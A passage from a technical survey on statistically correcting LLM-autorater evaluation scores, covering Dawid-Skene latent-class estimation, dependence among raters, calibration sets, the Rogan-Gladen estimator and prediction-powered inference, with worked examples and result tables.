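Scales with more levels require more data because the procedure has more rates to estimate, 20 per autorater on a five-point scale. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reduces this to five by using the order of the levels. On *SummEval*, a set of 1,600 news summaries with expert ratings, Ahn's method had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.545 when fitted to 50 summaries, against 0.514 for Dawid-Skene and 0.518 for a plain average. With all 1,600 summaries, the figures were 0.568, 0.561 and 0.543, in the same order. These gains are modest, and a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the scores are too high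 or too low overall.

### Counting observations and unknowns

The error rates can be identified only if there are at least as many freely varying frequencies in the data as unknowns. Three pass-or-fail autoraters can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of the patterns add up to 1, so seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the true score and two error rates for each autorater. With two autoraters, there are three free frequencies and five unknowns, so many different error rates fit the data equally well.

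Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate the error rates if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. For autoraters, the populations can be the responses of two evaluated models. If each autorater's error rates are the same for both models, there are four error rates and two true scores to estimate from six free frequencies.

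| Set-up | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two autoraters, one model | 3 | 5 |
| Two autoraters, two models, separate error rates | 6 | 10 |
| Two autoraters, two models, shared error rates | 6 | 6 |
| Three autoraters, one model | 7 | 7 |
| Four autoraters, one model | 15 | 9 |

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. A separate study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. This agreement is encouraging, but the two groups had very different infection rates. Developers usually want to compare models of similar quality, and if the two models' true scores are equal, the second model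 adds no new information about the autoraters' error rates.

Besides enough frequencies, the method needs assumptions about the autoraters, the most demanding of which is conditional independence. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests, where independence is less obvious.

As with a single autorater, the verdicts alone can't rule out the mirror-image solution in which good and bad swap places. Knowing that one autorater beats chance rules it out for the whole panel. With only three autoraters, each must be at least slightly informative, because an uninformative one would leave only two useful autoraters, which is too few to infer the error rates.

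People sometimes run the procedure with fewer raters than it requires. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine labels from two language models. The study set the starting values from 400 human labels and assumed in advance that the models were more often right than wrong. With two raters and one population, many solutions fit the verdicts equally well, so the result depends heavily on the human labels and that assumption.

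### What happens when autoraters share mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, for reasons such as overlapping training data. Latent-class estimation then mistakes shared error for accuracy. Suppose B sometimes copies A's verdict, right or wrong, and otherwise judges independently. Each autorater's true error rates and raw score stay the same as before. With unlimited responses, the Dawid-Skene model gives these estimates:

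| | B never copies A | B copies A half the time | B always copies A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated true score (actual: 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Estimated q1, q0 for A and B (actual: 0.90, 0.70) | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.96, 0.86 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Estimated q1, q0 for C (actual: 0.80, 0.60) | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.55 |
| Estimated chance that a response is good if A and B pass it | 90% | 98% | 100% |
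| Actual chance | 90% | 81% | 75% |

As B copies A more often, the estimated error rates of A and B fall and that of C rises, although C is the only autorater that provides independent evidence. The model's confidence in its labels increases even as they become less reliable. When B always copies A, the model assigns 100% probability to its label for every response, and about one in five of those labels is wrong.

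The developer cannot detect dependent errors from these data, because with seven unknowns and seven free frequencies the model reproduces the observed pattern exactly in all three columns. A fourth autorater would leave six frequencies for checking the fit, which could reveal a pair that agrees too often. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) studied the effects of dependent errors in medical testing. The dependence is likely to be severe when the panel consists of one model with several prompts, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes as an option.

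*CARE* (Zhao, Shin et al., 2026) compared ways of combining verdicts from panels of 11 to 20 small language models on six classification and preference datasets. Dawid-Skene was more accurate than a majority vote on three datasets and less accurate on the other three. On PKU-BETTER, a set of human preferences, it was right 55.1% of the time, against 70.1% for the majority vote. A developer without labels would not know which method was more accurate on their data.

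### Modeling the dependence

One response is to estimate how strongly the autoraters' errors depend on one another. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model from physics. An Ising model gives each autorater a tendency to pass responses and each pair of autoraters a coupling, which is positive if they tend to pass the same ones. Within the good responses, or within the bad ones, the probability of a pattern of verdicts x (1 for pass, 0 for reject) is proportional to

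exp(Σ h_j·x_j + Σ W_jk·x_j·x_k),

where h_j is autorater j's tendency and W_jk is the coupling between j and k. Setting every coupling to zero gives conditional independence. In the simpler version of the model, the couplings are the same for good and bad responses, and the best decision rule is a weighted vote. In the fuller version they can differ, so the rule also considers which autoraters agree.

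In a constructed example with three autoraters, the first and third usually agree and the second usually disagrees with them. Even with the correct error rates for each autorater, the independence calculation gives a 96.8% probability that a response is good when the first autorater rejects it and the other two pass it. The correct probability is 3.8%. The example is extreme because the first and third autoraters pass bad responses more often than good ones. But Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that when every autorater is better than chance, the independence rule can still misjudge a fixed share of responses no matter how many autoraters are added, while the best rule's error rate falls toward zero.

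They tested both versions with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were to decide whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was correct. Accuracy against the reference labels was as follows:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, different couplings |
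|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summarization | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The improvements are substantial, but the method needs more autoraters. Counting as before, the simpler version needs at least four (15 frequencies for 15 unknowns) and the fuller version at least five (31 for 31). The model also assumes that dependence between autoraters is pairwise, and that the hidden variable it infers is the human label. Balasubramanian and colleagues adjusted the settings by hand "for best performance". If performance here means accuracy against the reference labels, a developer without labels couldn't do the same.

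Zhao and colleagues instead add more hidden variables for influences that affect many autoraters at once, such as a response's length. One version of their method was more accurate than majority voting and Dawid-Skene on all six datasets, reaching 77.9% on PKU-BETTER. The other was less accurate than majority voting on three of the six.

Their method still needs a way to identify which hidden variable is quality. The default is to choose the one that explains the most shared variation in the scores, which will be length if the autoraters respond more strongly to length than to quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this rule may fail, so the developer needs human labels when the shared bias is strongest.

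These experiments mostly measure how many individual responses the combined verdict gets right, not how accurate the estimated true score is. A method that labels 90% of responses correctly can still misestimate the average score by up to 10 points if all its mistakes go in the same direction.

### Estimating the reliability of single decisions

A developer may also want to know which of the panel's decisions to trust. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) gives each decision a risk score without using labels, for panels that choose between two answers. The method fits a model that predicts each autorater's preference from the others' preferences. A decision gets a high risk score if the panel as a whole is undecided, if individual autoraters are unsure or depart from the model's predictions, or if preferences change when the answers are reordered or the instructions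 reworded.

They tested the score on five benchmarks, two of which had no reordered or reworded versions. The table shows how often the majority vote was wrong overall, and how often it was wrong in the half of decisions with the lowest risk scores:

| Benchmark | Autoraters | Error, all decisions | Error, lowest-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% |
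| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% |

The score can catch some unanimous mistakes. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every autorater preferred the answer that a human had labeled worse, but the panel's preference was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, so the risk score was 0.97 out of 1. On average, the method was somewhat better than simpler uncertainty measures at separating wrong decisions from right ones.

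The score ranks decisions by risk but doesn't give the probability that a decision is wrong. Without labels, the developer can't tell whether the error rate in the safer half is 6% or 24%. The safer half also isn't a random sample of the model's responses, so its average can't replace the true score. The method assumes that wrong decisions come with detectable signs, such as hesitation or sensitivity to wording. Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct decision, particularly when the autoraters share a bias.

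### Why agreement can't show that autoraters measure what people value

Even a large panel of autoraters with no detectable dependence can give a wrong estimate if they all respond to the same wrong feature. Suppose 60% of a model's responses are polished. Twenty autoraters each pass 95% of the polished responses and 10% of the others, and their verdicts are unrelated apart from the effect of polish. People like 70% of the polished responses and 20% of the others, so the true score is 0.5.

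Dawid-Skene will split the responses into two classes that explain the verdicts perfectly, but the classes are polished and unpolished. It will estimate a true score of 0.6, with q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.90 for every autorater. The values measured against human labels are q1 = 0.81 and q0 = 0.59. A test for leftover dependence will not detect any, because the autoraters are independent once polish is known. Adding more autoraters of the same kind makes these wrong estimates more precise.

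The verdicts would be the same if people cared only about polish, in which case 0.6 would be correct. No calculation can distinguish these two situations from the verdicts alone. Ba and colleagues therefore describe the hidden variable in their model as the panel's consensus, not correctness, and Ahn notes that a combined score inherits any bias that all the autoraters share. A small set of human labels would distinguish the situations, because people rating 100 of the responses that nearly every autorater passed would reject about 30 in the first situation and none in the second.

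## Building a calibration set and correcting for the autorater's error rates

A calibration set is a collection of outputs that have both a human label and an autorater score. It lets the developer measure the error rates that they had to assume or infer in the methods above. The developer estimates q1 from the outputs that people judged good and q0 from the outputs judged bad, then uses these two rates and the raw score to estimate the true score. Mistakes in choosing or labeling the outputs cause errors in this estimate.

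### Which outputs to label

The simplest calibration set is a random sample of the outputs, but it requires many labels when bad outputs are rare. In Jain and colleagues' data, where 7.5% of outputs were bad, finding 100 bad ones would take about 1,300 labels.

Labeling extra rejected outputs to find more bad ones distorts the estimated error rates. In the running example, the autorater passes 450 good and 150 bad responses and rejects 50 good and 350 bad ones. If people label 100 passes and 100 rejections, they will find about 87 good responses, of which the autorater passed 75, and about 113 bad ones, of which it rejected 88. The estimated rates are then q1 = 0.86 and q0 = 0.78 instead of 0.9 and 0.7, and the corrected score is 0.595, almost as far from the true 0.5 as the raw score of 0.6. Weighting each labeled pass by 6 and each labeled rejection by 4 restores the original proportions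 and the correct rates.

Choosing calibration outputs by their human label doesn't bias the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity depends only on the good outputs and specificity only on the bad ones, so the proportion of good to bad outputs can differ from the model's. A developer can add bad outputs from an older labeled collection if the autorater misjudges them at the same rate as the current model's bad outputs.

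### How many raters, and what to do when they disagree

Careless human labels make an autorater look worse than it is. Suppose each rater departs from the protocol at random on 10% of outputs, and half of the calibration outputs are good. Measured against one rater's labels, the autorater in the running example appears to have q1 = 0.84 and q0 = 0.64. A model with a true score of 0.80 gets a raw score of 0.78, and correcting it with those rates gives 0.875. Measured against the majority vote of three raters, the apparent rates are 0.88 and 0.68, and the corrected score is 0.82.

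Using three raters per output costs three times as much as using one, so some developers might save money by rechecking only the outputs on which the rater and the autorater disagree. This makes the autorater look too accurate, because it corrects the rater's mistakes where the autorater was right but misses the outputs on which both made the same mistake.

Raters also shouldn't see the autorater's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an autorater to check whether recommended items exist in a catalog, and acknowledges that its labeling form showed raters the verdict, which drew them toward it.

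In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) validated an autorater for open-ended geographic analyses. Three experts rated each of 69 analyses as good, partial or poor without knowing the autorater's score or which system had produced the analysis. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.56. Adding the autorater as a fourth rater gave 0.57, and replacing any one expert with it gave between 0.55 and 0.59.

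On a scale from 0 to 1, the autorater's scores averaged 0.01 higher than the experts'. Scores for individual analyses differed by an average of 0.20 in either direction, so with 69 analyses the 0.01 has an uncertainty of at least plus or minus 0.05. Slonim and colleagues also chose analyses to span low, middle and high autorater scores. This is a sensible way to test agreement, but the average difference in such a sample may not match the average difference over all of a system's outputs.

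Careful raters can disagree on an item because a single rater may consider more than one rating reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies such items. Most labeling forms hide this indeterminacy by requiring one choice. Suppose raters choose "good" for half of a model's outputs, and in 30% of the cases where they choose "bad" they would also have accepted "good". The model scores 0.50 if raters are asked which label fits best and 0.65 if they are asked whether "good" is acceptable. The 30% can't be estimated from the forced choices alone, because they are compatible with any percentage.

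This affects calibration because an autorater may resolve ambiguous cases differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues asked language models both kinds of question on 11 rating tasks. When rating the fluency of news summaries, models would also have accepted the positive label for 10% to 53% of their negative choices, depending on the model. Choosing an autorater by its agreement with forced human choices could therefore lead to a less accurate estimate. In one comparison on the fluency task, the autorater with the best agreement had an error 28 percentage points larger than that of the best available autorater when estimating the share of fluent summaries. The researchers had no data on which labels people would have accepted, so they varied the share of people's negative choices for which the positive label was also acceptable, using the range they had measured for the models.

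Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters how to handle ambiguous cases, for example with a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where that isn't possible, raters should mark every label they consider reasonable. For datasets that already have forced-choice ratings, they recovered most of the benefit in experiments by collecting both a forced choice and all reasonable labels on about 100 items. For a pass-or-fail correction, the developer must still decide whether an output that could reasonably pass or fail counts as a pass, and give human raters and the autorater the same rule.

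### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, showed how to estimate the share of people with a disease from an imperfect test. With autoraters, the reasoning starts from a model that produces only bad outputs. Out of 1,000, the autorater in the running example would pass 300. Replacing a bad output with a good one raises the expected number of passes by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The evaluated model has 600 passes, 300 more than the all-bad model, so it must have 300/0.6 = 500 good outputs. The general formula is the one that gave the bounds on θ earlier:

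θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

The numerator is the raw score minus the false-pass rate. The developer now substitutes estimates of q1 and q0 from the calibration set instead of assuming ranges for them.

The share of passes that are good can't reliably be measured once and applied to new scores, because it depends on the model's quality, which the developer is trying to estimate. q1 and q0 can stay the same when quality changes. For the model with a true score of 0.5, 450 of 600 passes are good, or 75%. For a model with a true score of 0.9, the same autorater passes 810 good and 30 bad outputs, so 96% of passes are good.

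Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a true score of 0.5 and calibration sets in which 25% to 75% of outputs were good. The Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased, while methods that rely on the mix of good and bad outputs did not. Landesberg and Narayan found the same with real autorater scores, using a test set in which 51% of outputs were good. The Rogan-Gladen bias averaged less than 0.007. Landesberg and Narayan's own method was off by 0.14 in one direction or the other when 30% or 70% of the calibration outputs were good. When the proportions matched, their method needed far fewer labels because it uses the autorater's numeric score, which contains more information than a pass or fail.

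The estimator also works for scales with more levels. The developer measures how often the autorater gives each grade to outputs of each true grade, puts these rates in a confusion matrix, and inverts it. This resolves the ambiguity in the three-level example above, because 100 outputs that people grade as middling are enough to distinguish an autorater that marks down 5% of them from one that marks down 30%.

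A scale with more grades requires more labels because there are more error rates to estimate, and a six-grade scale has 30. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on such a scale with an autorater that favored the middle grades, and used 200 labels for calibration. 250 of the papers truly deserved a "weak accept". The estimated count was 312 from the raw scores and 265 after correction. The correction also made the estimates noisier, raising the standard error for this grade from 2 papers to 12.

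### How precise the corrected score is

The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because the calibration set measures q1 and q0 imperfectly. With n test outputs, m1 good calibration outputs and m0 bad ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

- The term with n is the sampling error of the raw score.
- The term with m0 comes from estimating specificity. It has the weight (1 − θ)² because specificity affects only the bad share of the outputs.
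- The term with m1 comes from estimating sensitivity, which affects only the good share.
- Dividing by J² reverses the compression of true gaps in the raw scores and magnifies every error along with them.

Suppose p = 0.6, the test set is unlimited, and the calibration set has 100 outputs of each kind. Then the first term is zero, the second is 0.25 × 0.21/100 = 0.000525, and the third is 0.25 × 0.09/100 = 0.000225. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.0021, and its square root is 0.046. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.09, so the estimate is 0.50 ± 0.09.

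Scoring more outputs reduces only the first term. The other two set a minimum width that depends on the calibration set:

| Test outputs | 50 calibration labels | 200 calibration labels | 800 calibration labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.24 | ±0.18 | ±0.17 |
| 1,000 | ±0.19 | ±0.10 | ±0.07 |
| 10,000 | ±0.18 | ±0.09 | ±0.05 |
| Unlimited | ±0.18 | ±0.09 | ±0.04 |

With 200 calibration labels, there is little reason to score more than a few thousand outputs.

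Lee and colleagues use this variance for their confidence interval, with adjustments by Lang and Reiczigel (2014) that improve coverage in small samples. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set, and about two passes and two rejections to the test set. They also shift the interval's center slightly to allow for the uncertainty in J, and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. In the example, this gives 0.41 to 0.59, which is the corrected interval from the earlier simulations with 200 calibration labels.

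The formula treats outputs as independent, but they aren't always. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an autorater to find similar points in different reviews of the same scientific paper, and corrected the resulting rates with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. Pairs of points from the same paper tend to resemble each other, so the study repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling whole papers and drawing new error rates from the range compatible with the calibration labels. The calibration set still limits the precision, even though the study applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. If similar pairs were very rare, estimating the specificity from only 94 labels would by itself leave a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

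The correction can become useless with a weak autorater or very few labels. Fiedler notes that a small J makes it unstable. For autoraters that pass 96% of good outputs and fail 25% of bad ones, like those in Jain and colleagues' study, 100 calibration labels for each kind of output give a margin of error of about 0.17 when the model's true score is 0.9. The catalog study had only three labels for items that were not in MovieLens, a film catalog, and three of the four corrected rates for those items were negative. A corrected rate is negative whenever the raw score is lower than the estimated false-pass rate, and reporting it as zero would hide the problem.

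### When calibration saves human labels

People could instead label the evaluated model's outputs directly. For a true score of 0.5, 200 of these labels give a margin of ±0.07 without an autorater, narrower than the ±0.09 from 200 calibration labels and unlimited autorater scores. Only 120 direct labels would be needed to match the corrected score's margin.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than direct human labeling with the same number of labels. If the autorater is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, its accuracy must exceed about 85% for the corrected score to be more precise, even in the most favorable case, a true score of 0.5. At 90% accuracy, the corrected score is more precise for true scores between about 0.17 and 0.83. For a very good or very bad model, the autorater must be more accurate, because human labels vary little when nearly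 all outputs are of the same quality.

They placed seven language models on this map using Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, though the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons with human votes, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Whether an autorater is accurate enough therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

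For an autorater like the one in the running example, a calibration set saves labels only if it is used for several models. Measuring ten models directly to within 0.09 takes up to 1,200 labels, but one calibration set of 200 labels could correct all ten scores if the autorater's error rates are the same for every model.

A shared calibration set is especially useful for comparing models. Underestimating the autorater's specificity lowers every model's corrected score, so much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. For two models with true scores of 0.50 and 0.70, 200 calibration labels and unlimited autorater scores give each corrected score a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, but the 20-point gap has a margin of only about 4. Labeling 200 outputs from each model directly would give the gap a margin of about 9. If the autorater's error rates are not constant across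 the calibration set and both models, the error in the gap can be much larger than 4 points.

### Dividing the labels between good and bad outputs

If the developer can influence how many good and bad outputs the calibration set contains, an equal split usually isn't best. The variance formula favors the kind of output that contributes more uncertainty, either because it is more common or because the autorater makes more mistakes on it. For accurate autoraters, Lee and colleagues derive the approximate rule

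m0/m1 = (1/p − 1)·√[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)].

The error rates are unknown before calibration, so they propose an algorithm that starts with a small pilot:

1. Collect, for example, 10 good and 10 bad outputs, and estimate q1 and q0 after adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group.
2. Use these estimates and the raw score in the rule above to divide the full labeling budget.
3. Collect the remaining labels, keeping at least the pilot number of each kind.

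With 200 labels, an unlimited test set and the error rates of the running example, the rule gives:

| True score | Raw score | Bad and good labels | Margin with equal split | Margin with this split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 151 and 49 | ±0.14 | ±0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 107 and 93 | ±0.09 | ±0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 50 and 150 | ±0.09 | ±0.08 |

A pilot of 20 outputs estimates the error rates poorly, but this matters little because the margin of error changes slowly near the best split. If the autorater gets 9 of 10 good and 7 of 10 bad outputs right in the pilot and the raw score is 0.6, the algorithm allocates 97 labels to bad outputs and 103 to good ones, which gives nearly the same margin as the best split. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm gave shorter intervals than an equal split, including at other combinations of error rates.

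The rule doesn't account for the labeling needed to find outputs for the calibration set. If a model's true score is 0.9, people must label about 500 random outputs to find 50 bad ones. With 500 labels on the model's own outputs, they could estimate its score directly to within 0.03. The method is therefore most useful when a pool of labeled outputs already exists. The best split also depends on a model's raw score, so a calibration set meant for many models can't be optimal for each of them.

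### Results on real human votes

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six older models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the autorater. The true score was the share of comparisons in which users preferred the model's answer. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10% of the labeled comparisons for calibration and the rest as the test set. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true score in 95% to 99% of trials. The intervals were wide, with total lengths between 0.18 and 0.27.

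This test supports the statistical method on real votes, but under favorable conditions. The calibration and test comparisons came from the same collection, so the autorater's error rates on the two sets differed only by chance. The test doesn't show how well the method works for a model whose outputs nobody has labeled.

Correcting the scores didn't always improve the ranking. The table shows how often each method put all six models in the order given by human votes:

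| Autorater | Labels used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already gave the right order in most trials, and a correction based on few labels added enough noise to make the order wrong more often. In the version with more calibration labels, the correction helped. The raw scores did worse there because the test set was smaller.

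Correcting all the models' scores with the same pair of error rates cannot change their order if J is above zero. A correction can repair a ranking only if it uses different error rates for different models, which requires enough labels to measure those differences. If the differences come from a known feature, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results, weighted by how common each group is.

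### Adding limits on the error rates

The Rogan-Gladen estimator takes only the autorater's error rates from the calibration set. If the labels are a random sample of the evaluated model's own outputs, the share that people judged good is also direct evidence about θ, which the estimator does not use. Maximum likelihood uses both kinds of evidence by finding the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the observed labels and scores most probable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of this estimate. With 200 such labels and unlimited autorater scores, the margin in the running example is about ±0.055, compared with ±0.07 for the human labels alone and ±0.09 for Rogan-Gladen. Prediction-powered inference, a related method for labels on the evaluated model, can reach the same precision.

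With only a few dozen labels, the fitted error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by assuming that the autorater's error rates lie within set limits and estimating them with constrained maximum likelihood.

The method takes the limits from the same human labels. For each rate, it starts by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, updates that distribution with the observed counts, and keeps the central 75% of the result. If people label 10 outputs good and 10 bad, and the autorater gets 9 of the good ones and 7 of the bad ones right, q1 must lie between about 0.71 and 0.94, and q0 between about 0.51 and 0.82. These ranges narrow as people label more outputs. The method then searches for the best fit, moving any rate that leaves its range back to the nearest limit.

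The limits reduce variance but add some bias. By construction, a 75% range misses the true rate about a quarter of the time, and when it does, the fit cannot reach the true value. Shen and colleagues analyze this trade-off in the extreme case where each range is a single value. If the values are right, the estimate is more precise than unconstrained maximum likelihood whenever the autorater's scores carry any information. If they are wrong, some error remains no matter how much data the developer collects.

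Suppose a developer in the running example fixes q0 at 0.75 instead of the correct 0.70. With unlimited autorater scores, the estimate of θ converges to 0.54. Unconstrained maximum likelihood has a larger typical error than this estimate when there are fewer than about 105 human labels, and a smaller one when there are more. Fixing q0 at a wrong value can therefore give a more accurate estimate when labels are scarce. When most outputs are good, the limits on sensitivity matter most, because an error in q1 then affects more of the outputs.

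Shen and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, comparing it with prediction-powered inference and other estimators:

| Task | Evaluated model | Autorater | Reduction in mean squared error | With separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in classifying toxic comments | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | up to 9% | up to 23% |
| Unsafe responses | Alpaca 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | around 9% | over 30% |

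The last column shows results for a version that groups outputs by the autorater's confidence and estimates error rates in each group. Mean squared error combines bias and variance, and with ordinary sampling it is inversely proportional to the number of labels. A 9% reduction therefore has the same effect as about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction the same effect as about 43% more. The gains were largest with few labels, and the bias was small in both tasks. The version with separate groups could lose its advantage when the limits were very wide.

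The limits alone bring modest gains because they contain no information beyond the labels already in the fit. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that using the same labels twice also falls outside the paper's theory. Limits from another source could help more because they would add new information. Shen and colleagues propose taking limits from a task with many human labels and using them on a second task with few, but the estimate would then depend on whether the autorater's error rates are similar on both tasks.

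## Correcting with human labels on the evaluated model itself

If people label a random sample of the evaluated model's own outputs, the developer no longer needs the autorater's sensitivity and specificity, on which the Rogan-Gladen formula depends. The developer only needs the average amount by which the autorater's scores exceed the human labels. Subtracting this average error from the raw score is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), a name that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The result is unbiased however poor the autorater is. Estimates made without new human labels have no such guarantee, so the standard for judging them is the accuracy that PPI would achieve with a few hundred new labels.

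### Subtracting the average error

The autorater scores a large test set, which gives the raw score p. People label a smaller random sample of the model's outputs, and the autorater scores those as well. The estimate is

p − (average autorater score − average human label),

where both averages in the brackets are over the labeled sample.

Suppose people label 200 responses from the model in the running example and find 100 of them good, while the autorater passes 120 of them. The autorater's average error is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Subtracting this from the raw score of 0.60 gives the correct 0.50.

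The estimate is unbiased because the autorater's average score cancels out. Over many repetitions, the raw score averages p and the measured error averages p − θ, so the difference averages θ for any value of p. If an autorater passes everything, its raw score is 1 and its measured error is the share of labeled outputs that people marked bad, so the estimate is the share they marked good. The same reasoning applies to numeric scores and win rates.

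The guarantee requires the labeled outputs to be a random sample from the same population as the test set. Adding bad outputs to the labeled sample, which is harmless for Rogan-Gladen, would bias PPI unless the developer reweights them. If the labeled outputs came from another model, PPI would subtract the autorater's average error on that model's outputs, which is correct only if the average error is the same for both models.

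With an unlimited test set, the precision of the PPI estimate depends on how much the autorater's error varies from one output to the next. In the example, the error is +1 on the 15% of outputs it wrongly passes, −1 on the 5% it wrongly rejects, and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the human labels. With 200 human labels, the 95% margin is ±0.060 for PPI and ±0.069 for the labels alone.

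Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation to combine a small survey with easily obtained information about everyone who was not surveyed. They call it the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch*.

### Choosing how much weight to give the autorater

A weak autorater can make PPI less precise than human labels alone, because its errors may vary more than the labels do. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the autorater's contribution by a weight λ:

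average human label + λ·(p − average autorater score on the labeled outputs).

The part in brackets compares the labeled sample with the whole test set. If the autorater passes a larger share of the labeled outputs than of the others, the sample probably has a larger share of good outputs than the test set, so the formula lowers the estimate. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives basic PPI. Any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased because the part in brackets has an expected value of zero.

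The best weight for an unlimited test set is

λ = Cov(human label, autorater score) / Var(autorater score),

the slope of a regression of human labels on autorater scores. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues show what this means for pass-or-fail scores: the slope is the share of passes that are good minus the share of rejections that are good. In the example, 75% of passes and 12.5% of rejections are good, so the weight is 0.625. For a useless autorater the two shares are equal and the weight is zero.

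To see why a weight of 1 is too high here, suppose the autorater happens to pass 128 of the 200 labeled responses, or 64% instead of 60%. If passes and rejections are good at their usual rates, people will find 96 + 9 = 105 good responses. Human labels alone then give an estimate of 0.525. Basic PPI subtracts the full 4 points, which overcorrects to 0.485. PPI++ subtracts 0.625 × 4 = 2.5 points and gives 0.50.

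The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between human labels and autorater scores. With the best weight and an unlimited test set, n labels combined with autorater scores give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone. In the example, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels give the same precision as 320 labels alone, and the margin is ±0.055.

The same autorater is less helpful for a better model. The table shows the margins from 200 random labels and unlimited autorater scores:

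| | True score 0.5 | True score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.089 | ±0.074 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.069 | ±0.042 |
| Basic PPI | ±0.060 | ±0.047 |
| PPI++ | ±0.055 | ±0.036 |
| Best weight | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| Equivalent number of human labels | 320 | 264 |

For the better model, basic PPI gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the autorater. Basic PPI uses a weight of 1, and ignoring the autorater is the same as using a weight of 0, so this happens whenever the best weight is below one half and therefore closer to 0.

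A finite test set divides the best weight by 1 + n/N, where n is the number of human labels and N is the number of outputs with only an autorater score. For the model with a true score of 0.5, adding autorater scores to 200 human labels gives an estimate as precise as one from 291 labels alone when N is 1,000, and 318 when N is 20,000. Beyond about 100 autorater scores per human label, more scores barely improve the precision.

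### Comparison with error-rate correction

Chen and colleagues prove that basic PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples for every autorater that is better than chance but imperfect. They also prove that PPI++ with the best weight matches maximum likelihood for pass-or-fail scores, and that no other well-behaved estimator using the same data is more precise in large samples. These proofs assume that the labeled outputs are a random sample of the evaluated model's outputs, which Rogan-Gladen doesn't require.

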